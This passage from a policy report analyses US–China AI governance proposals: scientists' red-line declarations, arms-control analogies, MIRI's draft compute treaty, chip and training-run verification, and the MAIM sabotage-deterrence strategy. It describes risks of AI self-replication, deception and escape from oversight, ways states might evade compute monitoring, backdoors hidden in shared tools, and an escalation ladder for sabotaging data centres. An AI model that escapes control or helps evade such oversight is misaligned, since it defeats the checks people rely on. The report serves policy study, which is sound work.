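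Developers may already have crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, by the signatories' own account. They wrote in London that some frontier systems can carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They asked for testing, delays and controls on who may use the models, but not for the immediate shutdown that the Oxford signatories had attached to red lines. No existing institution could rule on whether anyone has crossed the line.

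The London statement also names particular countries, which the other three full texts (Oxford, Beijing and Venice) do not. Its signatories say that "leading AI jurisdictions" have a particular responsibility for coordination, and they single out the United States and China. This resembles Hedley Bull's view that great powers have special duties in keeping international order. The statement leans towards a concert because it gives these countries a duty to coordinate but no right to command.

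The English and Chinese versions differ slightly on how much cooperation is necessary. The main recommendation in English is that states "commit to prevention efforts", which a government could do alone, while in Chinese states promise to work together on prevention. An English account from Tsinghua's institute IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), has "coordinated prevention efforts". On the wording of this recommendation alone, the English version would support parallel restraint and the Chinese version the beginnings of a concert. The difference may just be a loose translation, since the English version elsewhere calls for coordinated action.

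### Classifying the clauses

The clauses differ too much for one label to fit a whole statement.

| Clause | Who would decide | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| National registration, audits and red lines (Oxford, Beijing) | Each government | Parallel restraint |
| Shutdown of every copy (Oxford) | Not stated | Parallel restraint with mutual help |
| Safety assurance framework (Venice) | Each government | Parallel restraint |
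| Emergency agreements between authorities (Venice) | The participating states, by an unstated rule | A concert if only great powers took part, otherwise a wider institution |
| International body for standards (Venice, Shanghai) | Not stated | None of the three if open to all states |
| Market access (Beijing, Venice) | Not stated | A directorate if the two powers set the standard, otherwise none of the three |
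| Special responsibility of leading jurisdictions (London) | No decision rule | Leans towards a concert |
| Legal compact on hacking ability (London) | Governments and developers | Unclear |

The compact is unclear because the signatories did not say whether each government would sign a separate one with its own companies or all the governments would share one. None of the clauses creates a condominium, because none would give any two states joint authority over a model, a laboratory or permission to train models.

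It is also doubtful that these are US–China proposals, because some of the signatories came from other countries. Of the nineteen people who signed in Oxford, four worked at Chinese institutions, five at American universities and seven in Canada or Britain. Yoshua Bengio, one of the four founders, is based in Montreal. The signatories in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

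A dialogue can include people from several countries and still have a bilateral purpose. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting participants from other countries even when the main aim is to improve safety in the United States and China, because their presence makes the meeting look less like a contest between the two. They add that it may also protect participants from accusations of dealing with an adversary.

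Proposals should be classified by who would run the arrangement. The signatories mostly addressed "states" and "the international community", so the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements are better described as plans for worldwide governance that could hardly work without the United States and China. Calling them US–China plans would suggest that the coordinating body belonged to the two governments, which nobody proposed. The London statement comes closest to being a US–China plan, although its signatories gave the same responsibility to other jurisdictions with significant AI capabilities.

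### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The description fits the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy much better, because that dialogue has only two sides. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds since October 2019. They list the dialogue's published results as project reports from each side and three reports on terminology, and mention no joint declaration.

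Reports on terminology matter because the two governments have never defined the "human control" over nuclear decisions that they affirmed in November 2024, and in 2026 they could not agree on one name for AI. Guest and colleagues suggest that convening experts to write a glossary may itself be a useful basis for cooperation.

The dialogue's agenda is international security, not the whole future of advanced AI. The Tsinghua team's 2026 volume draws on the dialogue and covers military uses, disinformation, safety and the two countries' different paths to AGI. The volume mainly recommends more dialogue. Xiao Qian proposes better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as advance notice of an exercise, that make a rival's actions less alarming.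 For civilian AI, Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to promote a way of grading risks that a broader range of countries could accept.

These ideas include no penalties or shared authority, so they could lead to a concert at most. The dialogue fits none of the three models, because scholars cannot restrain armies or companies on a government's behalf. Third states are not represented in it, but they would not be obliged to follow its participants' suggestions.

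The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association also issued a joint statement on biosecurity and AI in biotechnology. They identified shared concerns and called for oversight and responsible practices. Such a narrow subject probably makes a joint text easier to write, since neither side has to take a position on military AI or chips.

### Common ground in official and company documents

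The scientists who reached agreement in Venice may not represent opinion in either country. Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, excluding international declarations and think-tank reports. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line and labelled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by type of risk and method of governance. Two authors then independently graded each overlap as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved disagreements through discussion.

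| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New institutions and rules; labelling of AI content; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
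| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on ordinary product quality. The red lines concern dangerous capabilities, where the overlap is only moderate and uneven. The researchers found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or escape oversight, but the American documents discussed both far more. In 2024, a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped it. A Chinese benchmark tested for hazardous chemicals but classed them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography.

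The same heading can also cover different practices. Under President Biden's executive order, American developers had to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, or above $10^{23}$ for models trained on biological sequences. China required companies to register algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Both are forms of registration, but the American rule was a response to what powerful models might do, while the Chinese rule was concerned with how the public might act. American documents treated outside audits as desirable in themselves, while Chinese documents offered them as an option for companies that could not do the work internally. Governments that adopted the Oxford clauses on registration and audits might therefore wrongly believe they had accepted the same rules.

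Siddiqui and colleagues assign topics to different channels. They want the two governments to discuss testing for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. The latter was also the main concern of the London signatories two years after the study's documents were collected. Standards bodies would deal with reliability, and Track II groups with newer ideas such as compute thresholds. The weak overlap on limits to compute suggests poor prospects for agreements that depend on such limits.

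The grades are judgements, and the team did not formally measure agreement between coders. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. The researchers add that the areas of common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable. Siddiqui, the lead author, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, so the study is not a fully independent check on the dialogues.

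### Do governments use the wording?

Statements from unofficial dialogues can be classified by what would exist if governments carried them out, just as an unratified treaty can. The signatories cannot commit a state, and their statements have not created any model of joint rule.

Supporters of the dialogues also claim that governments later borrow the scientists' wording. Ya-Qin Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but cites no specific document and has an interest in IDAIS's success.

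The best evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, which published a framework for managing severe risks in July 2025. The framework uses red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, which includes most of the Beijing list. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 advanced models against these indicators. Two of its scientists had signed the Venice statement, so direct influence is plausible.

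The laboratory may also have influenced the scientists. According to Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024. That was four months after the Beijing statement but two months before the scientists in Venice called for early-warning thresholds. The laboratory's framework is guidance for developers, not a government rule.

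Official Chinese texts offer weaker evidence. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, includes emergency response, sharing information about threats, and platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. All three resemble parts of the Venice statement, but they are standard ideas in safety regulation. Concordia AI notes that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that nobody has publicly identified the bodies that would carry it out.

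Some official language predates the scientists' statements. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. The Council met in July, three months before the Oxford signatories asked for rapid shutdown. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons goes back to a Western formula of 2022, not to the scientists.

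Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech at the same conference in July 2026, the first time he is known to have done so. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, one contributor doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by losing control as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. If so, Chinese leaders and AI safety researchers may be using the same phrase but disagree about what governments should prevent.

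Any ideas borrowed from these dialogues seem to be ones that a country can apply alone, such as red lines and warning levels. No government has set up the coordinating body proposed in the Venice statement or made market access depend on an international AI audit. In July 2025, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Its announced aims were to share the benefits of AI, narrow the gap between countries and coordinate governance, but the announcement gave it no power to enforce red lines.

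## Treaty proposals modelled on arms control

The scientists in the unofficial dialogues wanted international standards for AI but mostly did not say who would write or enforce them. Proposals modelled on arms control are more specific, and usually give Washington and Beijing the leading role. They borrow from treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union worked out between themselves.

### How two powers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

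Two nuclear-armed states drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them and the other members promised not to acquire any.

Washington and Moscow had also created the forum, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to a history of the American arms control agency released by the U.S. Department of State. They chaired it jointly, and each submitted its own draft treaty in 1965. In June 1967 NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Draft* reported that they had agreed on a common text, which still had no clause on inspection. The other members could debate the finished parts while the two powers continued to negotiate the inspection clause.

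On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament list as two documents. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Lyndon Johnson (1967) treated the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states as settled and said the issue was now whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse.

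Canada's delegate then commented on the text point by point, and several delegations proposed different wording. The co-chairmen issued a revised draft in January 1968 and agreed on more changes on 31 May, while the UN General Assembly was considering the treaty.

Inspection was difficult partly because of America's allies. Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, owned all the nuclear material for peaceful use in its member countries. Even officials of the host governments needed Euratom's consent to inspect four of its facilities. According to the U.S. Department of State's history, the American co-chairman therefore told the Soviet side that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was to do the inspecting, would need an agreement with Euratom.

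Four states voted against the treaty in the General Assembly and 21 abstained, according to the list the IAEA printed with the text. The abstainers included France, which already had nuclear weapons, and India, which later built them.

The drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembled a directorate, because the United States and the Soviet Union settled the text and then expected everyone else to accept a rule that left their own arsenals in place. But it is a general treaty in form. It binds only states that join, and India, Pakistan and Israel never did. It also did not create a US–Soviet council that could later change members' duties.

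### Kissinger and Allison's call for talks

In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison applied this history to AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They wrote that there were "just two AI superpowers", because only the United States and China had the talent, institutions and computing power to train the most advanced models. The United States and the Soviet Union had also been "duopolists". Both had wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other states and from terrorists, and they had discussed how to do so while remaining enemies. Kissinger and Allison thought Washington and Beijing could find a similar common interest.

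Kissinger and Allison did not want joint rule. They recalled that after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed sharing the atomic bomb with Stalin and Churchill in a great-power "condominium". The idea grew into a plan for a UN authority that alone would own atomic weapons, which the Soviet representative rejected in 1946. Kissinger and Allison concluded that no great power gives up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. They put three recent ideas in the same class as these postwar plans: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a global regulator.

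"The Path to AI Arms Control", by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, proposed starting modestly, with a private meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each leader would explain how he saw the dangers of AI, what his government was doing about them, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes, and would eventually lead to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

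Kissinger and Allison listed three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development. Its progress happens in people's minds and in laboratories, so an adversary can't count it the way it can count missiles. And it moves too fast for the decades of bargaining that arms control took. Later proposals partly address the second difference, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. The third difference is a problem for Kissinger and Allison's own plan, which had at least four stages before any agency could start work.

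The summit and the advisory group would have begun a concert, with two powers consulting regularly and each restraining its own companies. The later stages are harder to label because Kissinger and Allison did not specify a decision rule or a penalty. If the countries with advanced programmes wrote the rules first and the rest joined afterwards, the process would follow the same order as the NPT.

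Biden and Xi did meet that November, but agreed only that their experts should talk. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* had given one reason for doubt, which was that Washington was asking Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while imposing export controls aimed specifically at China.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would bar all members, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Kissinger and Allison thought no great power would accept such a halt. The draft's limits apply to compute.

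| Training run | Rule for every member |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs an advance report, approved techniques, and consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training, above $10^{23}$ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

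By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. People could keep using them, since developers had published many for download and nobody could recall the copies.

Members would also have to bring their AI chips under monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about \$500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Members would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them.

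The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Members would have to forbid work on more efficient training methods and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

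The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, makes the important decisions. It appoints the head of the technical body, sets policy and adopts the budget. It can amend any article by consensus, and amendments apply to every member. Other members may recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly. They expect some powerful states to bargain for a seat and take no position on which states should get one.

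Consensus also protects the two powers from each other. A challenge inspection, which is a surprise visit to a suspicious site, needs the consent of the whole council, so either power could block one on its own territory. Either power could apparently also block a formal finding that a member has broken the agreement, since the draft requires consensus for every "proactive" decision. Brazil could not block an inspection of a data centre on its territory, and would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in if the United States and China agreed to send them.

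Scher and colleagues would apply the same compute limits to every state but give only two states a vote. The NPT, by contrast, set unequal limits, allowing a few states to keep nuclear weapons while the rest renounced them.

#### States that stay out or leave

The draft would make it hard for non-members to buy AI chips, with a presumption of approval for sales to members and of denial for sales to anyone else. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member's data centre, though Scher and colleagues also mention closing that route. A member would need approval from both council members to buy chip-making machines, because it might build factories and then withdraw.

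If a state kept developing dangerous AI, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take such action against any state, including another member, on credible evidence and without a prior council vote. It would have to announce its target and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change a government. Members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, although a council member that had ordered a strike could presumably veto any criticism of it.

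Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That stretches the article, which covers cases in which "an armed attack occurs". They also cite precedents, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force against a weapons programme, but not that other states would promise in advance to accept it.

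A member could withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be a target afterwards. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which withdrew from the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They write that a single failure on that scale would be intolerable with superintelligence.

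#### Three labels for one draft

Because the limits are equal, the arrangement between Washington and Beijing leans towards a concert. The two would consult continuously and change the limits only by agreement. They would also show restraint in Robert Jervis's sense, because each would forgo gains it could have made. The United States, for example, would be ceding its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit.

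The approval of medium-sized runs goes further. An American company that wanted to train a model with $10^{23}$ FLOP would need a Chinese inspector's consent, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's, so the two governments would have a condominium over permission to train in that range. An optional feature of the monitoring system would also be a step towards condominium, since it would let the council remotely switch off chips if it could not verify what they were doing.

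The two powers would act as a directorate towards all other states. They would set the rules between themselves, and a state that refused those rules would lose access to chips and might face an attack. A state that joined would have consented to the original arrangement, but it would also be bound by later amendments on which it had no vote. The label would fit less well if the council admitted many more members.

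### How long sixteen chips would take

A group of 16 H100s is the largest that the draft would leave unmonitored. The time that $n$ chips need for a training run of $C$ operations is

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times r},$$

where $r$ is the number of useful operations that each chip performs per second. At its peak, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in a standard number format. Scher and colleagues assume a less precise format, which roughly doubles the peak, and assume that the chip achieves half of that in practice. The two adjustments cancel out, so $r$ is about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$. For the draft's upper limit,

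$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or two years. The same calculation for larger clusters gives very different results.

| H100s | Time to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 2,000 | 1.4 hours | 5.9 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The last row is optimistic because real runs on so many chips would waste more of their capacity. Even so, a large data centre could exceed the limit in a few hours. Monthly inspections would be of little use, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring. If the technical body could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

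The small cluster appears safer by comparison, but it could still reach the $10^{23}$ limit for further training of an old model in about 73 days. Ten such clusters would reach $10^{24}$ in the same time if their owners could link them efficiently over the internet. The draft forbids both such linking and research into how to do it.

#### Faster algorithms

Compute limits also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would, after $t$ years, achieve what takes $3^t \times 10^{24}$ FLOP today. After about fifteen months, it would produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which used four times the limit.

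After one year of such progress, the 16-chip cluster could match a present-day $10^{24}$ FLOP run in eight months instead of two years, and after three years it could do so in 27 days. After a little over four years, the run would need less than $10^{22}$ FLOP and would be legal without anyone's approval.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research and let the head of the technical body tighten the limits at short notice. Tests on newly trained models would show whether algorithms were improving despite the ban. But algorithms may also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. One secret discovery of that size could reduce the inspectors' safety margin by nearly two years.

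### How inspectors could check

The most detailed public account of how to verify such rules comes from researchers at the think tank RAND and elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, begin with declarations. Owners of large chip clusters would report what they own and what they use it for, and a verifier would then have to answer four questions:

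- Are the reports of what the chips did true?
- Did that activity follow the rules?
- Did the declared clusters also do something that their owners left out?
- Does anyone have an undeclared cluster?

A party that wants to cheat will exploit the question the verifier is worst at answering, so the whole system is only as reliable as the verifier's answer to that question.

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 2,000 H100s and reports that it uses them only to answer users' questions with an old model, but is in fact training a new model on them.

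The verifier would start by accounting for the chips. Inspectors would take random samples and trace each chip from the factory through every owner to its destruction, using identity numbers that are hard to fake. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. Chips that customers already have would be harder to find.

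Next, inspectors would visit the building. They could check its design for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and install tamper-evident cameras. Satellites and power records could help them find undeclared sites, though they might miss one underground or under water. The largest centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000.

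In this example the chips are where the company said they would be, so the inspectors must find out what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Devices on the network cables could record random samples of the data passing between chips. Separate, trusted chips could repeat random parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. Power meters could show that the centre uses more electricity than answering questions should require, and inspectors could check whether the declared work runs suspiciously slowly. Scher and colleagues add a cruder method that uses current technology, which is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training needs much faster connections than answering questions does, so this would largely confine the centre to permitted work.

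Finally, someone working on an AI project might report a violation, and large projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular private meetings between staff and verifiers. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families under Scher and colleagues' draft. These methods need no new technology, so they are the quickest to introduce. Their weakness is that a government might use only a small, closely watched team, and AI systems may take over more of the work that people would otherwise do.

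#### Commercial secrecy

Companies will object that inspectors could steal their models, data and methods. Baker and colleagues propose a shared computing room to prevent this. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so the owner cannot fake the tests. The owner guards the doors and cables, so only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" can leave. Confidential computing, a feature of newer AI chips, could offer similar protection without a special room, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. But security researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the current ones would withstand an attack by a determined state.

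Scher and colleagues' draft gives companies less protection. The technical body's staff could examine all the code and data for a monitored run under supervision, but could not take any of it away. However, the body would have to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The draft requires precautions for trade secrets, but it is hard to see how a French or Korean developer could rely on them.

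#### Could a state still cheat?

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they considered, but many of these answers depend on equipment that nobody has yet built or tested. Fitting sensors to existing chips would mean making and installing perhaps millions of devices. Replacing insecure chips would be worse, since four million H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion. In the first years of an agreement, the two powers would depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies.

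Baker and colleagues also consider a much larger scale than the draft does, with thousands of chips running for several months. By the formula above, 2,000 H100s would perform about $10^{25}$ operations in two months, ten times the draft's upper limit. A method that reliably detects a violation of that size might miss a smaller one that the draft also prohibits.

Baker and colleagues also disagree with Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last for decades. They think it is probably impossible to hold AI below a fixed level indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If they are right, such a halt would require an ever wider search for ever smaller clusters. They think verification can let governments understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

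Each of these methods is compatible with more than one kind of joint rule. Verification would support a concert or parallel restraint if American and Chinese inspectors checked each other, but a directorate if the two powers used the same sensors to inspect everyone else. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organisation should do the checking.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this is already starting to happen. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

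Suppose the United States began a crash project to build superintelligence. China would have two fears. The Americans might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or they might keep control and gain overwhelming power over China. Either would give Beijing a reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. If Washington expected that, it would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state could choose from a ladder of increasingly hostile acts:

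1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. secretly corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
3. openly hacking data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. attacking those sites physically
5. threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

They argue that moving a data centre underground would not solve the problem. It would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

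Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. They add that a treaty without verification or a threat of force would be "toothless". They wrote this in March 2025, before Baker and colleagues and Scher and colleagues published more detailed plans for verification. Those plans meet the objection on paper, but they depend on equipment that is still missing. Scher and colleagues also include a threat of force.

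Sabotage has problems of its own as a basis for stability. A project is at risk if any rival considers it unacceptable, so the most suspicious government in effect sets the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government might also blame a rival for an ordinary failure and strike back. During the Cold War, a nuclear attack would have been unmistakable, and the threat to retaliate depended on that.

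Under MAIM, a system of mutual sabotage, the two powers share no decisions and no responsibility for other states. Each holds back because the other would stop it, which is how Jervis describes an ordinary balance of power. MAIM is therefore not a form of co-management. It isn't parallel restraint either, since neither side has promised to limit anything. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it needs no "lengthy treaty negotiations".

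Hendrycks and colleagues want some agreements to make the standoff safer. The two sides would explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They might also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable. The threat of sabotage could persuade them to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site obeys the rules. If they consulted regularly on these matters and kept their agreements, a concert could grow out of the balance of power. The proposal also mentions joint off-switches, but does not specify whether both governments would have to consent before a system could run. If so, the switches would amount to a small condominium.

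#### Keeping chips from others

Deterrence works poorly against terrorists and reckless regimes, so the second part of the strategy is non-proliferation. Governments would treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Exporters would need a licence for each sale, officials would check that the chips stayed where they belonged, and the chips could shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.

The comparison between AI chips and uranium is useful up to a point. Both are scarce, hard to make and necessary for the dangerous product, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. Unlike uranium, however, a given stock of chips becomes three times as potent each year. Someone who steals a finished model also needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it, so the strategy includes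 better security for the models themselves.

As written, the text is largely a plan for American export controls that China might copy for its own reasons. It appeals to an interest that all states share in keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", but its example of smuggling is a shipment that goes through Singapore to China, and one of its aims is to keep the Western world at the forefront. The United States and China would be acting as a directorate if they jointly decided which states could have chips. The text doesn't quite propose this, and separate export controls would not amount to it.

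Both Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allow attacks on data centres if milder measures fail. The draft treaty would set conditions for an attack, require a review afterwards, and ask more than a hundred governments to accept these terms in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave the decision to attack to each state. A third state that hosted a suspect data centre might be attacked under either proposal, but it would have promised not to object only under the treaty.

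## Proposals for jointly run AI research and development

Draft treaties like the one by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China hold back the most advanced AI. Other authors want rival states to work on AI together. Some would have American and Chinese scientists share safety research while companies in each country keep building their own models. Under more ambitious plans, the two governments would share an institution that tests models or licenses training. Under the most ambitious, governments would build the most advanced AI in a single project they jointly control.

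Shared research gives nobody joint authority, so only a common institution or a single project could be a condominium.

### The Baruch Plan

The idea of jointly controlling a dangerous technology dates from the first year of the nuclear age. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, asked the new UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. It would control uranium supplies and run the plants that made bomb material, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and other harmless projects under licence.

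Baruch argued that a single operator would make inspection easier, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would obviously be breaking the rules. He also argued that the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, or it might fail to recognise misuse. Both arguments apply to AI. If only one laboratory may train very large models, any other large training run is a violation, and inspectors who build such models themselves will know what to look for.

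No great power could have vetoed a punishment under the plan. Baruch thought there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American report on which he built, did not go so far, and Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the automatic punishments as Baruch's addition.

The plan's timetable was a problem for Moscow because the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Washington feared Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up its bombs without adequate controls. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It abstained when the commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, and by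 early 1947 the plan had failed. A fairer timetable might not have saved it. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, were not convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

The plan would have put a worldwide authority in charge, so it was not a condominium of two powers. It is still the closest precedent for a joint AI project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers tend to treat its failure as a warning.

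### Sharing safety research

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this case and consider which AI research would be similarly safe to share. They see four ways in which cooperation could backfire:

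- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance.
- It could help a rival to catch up.
- It could reveal secrets from another field, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- A partner could plant a backdoor or misuse shared computers.

They conclude that research on verification and on common protocols carries less risk than research on evaluations and infrastructure. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed. A partner might hide a flaw in a verification tool to cheat later, but the tool's developers could publish its design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Protocols mostly codify what everyone already knows. They suggest, for example, a common definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel of September 2026 still lacks.

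Evaluation methods are riskier to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own models. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

China is an equal partner in this kind of work. It has been the largest foreign collaborator of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues examine only the risks of cooperation, so the areas they recommend are the least dangerous but may not be the most useful. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are similarly cautious about the government dialogue. They would limit it to exchanging technical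 practices, with no negotiation and no discussion of access to American models.

Most of the proposed joint research fits none of the three models of joint rule. The exception might be an international research cluster, a large set of computers that several states would build and maintain together. If the United States and China both had to approve each use, they would have a small condominium over the computers, but Bucknall and colleagues do not specify who would decide how they are used.

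### A common regulator: Plan A

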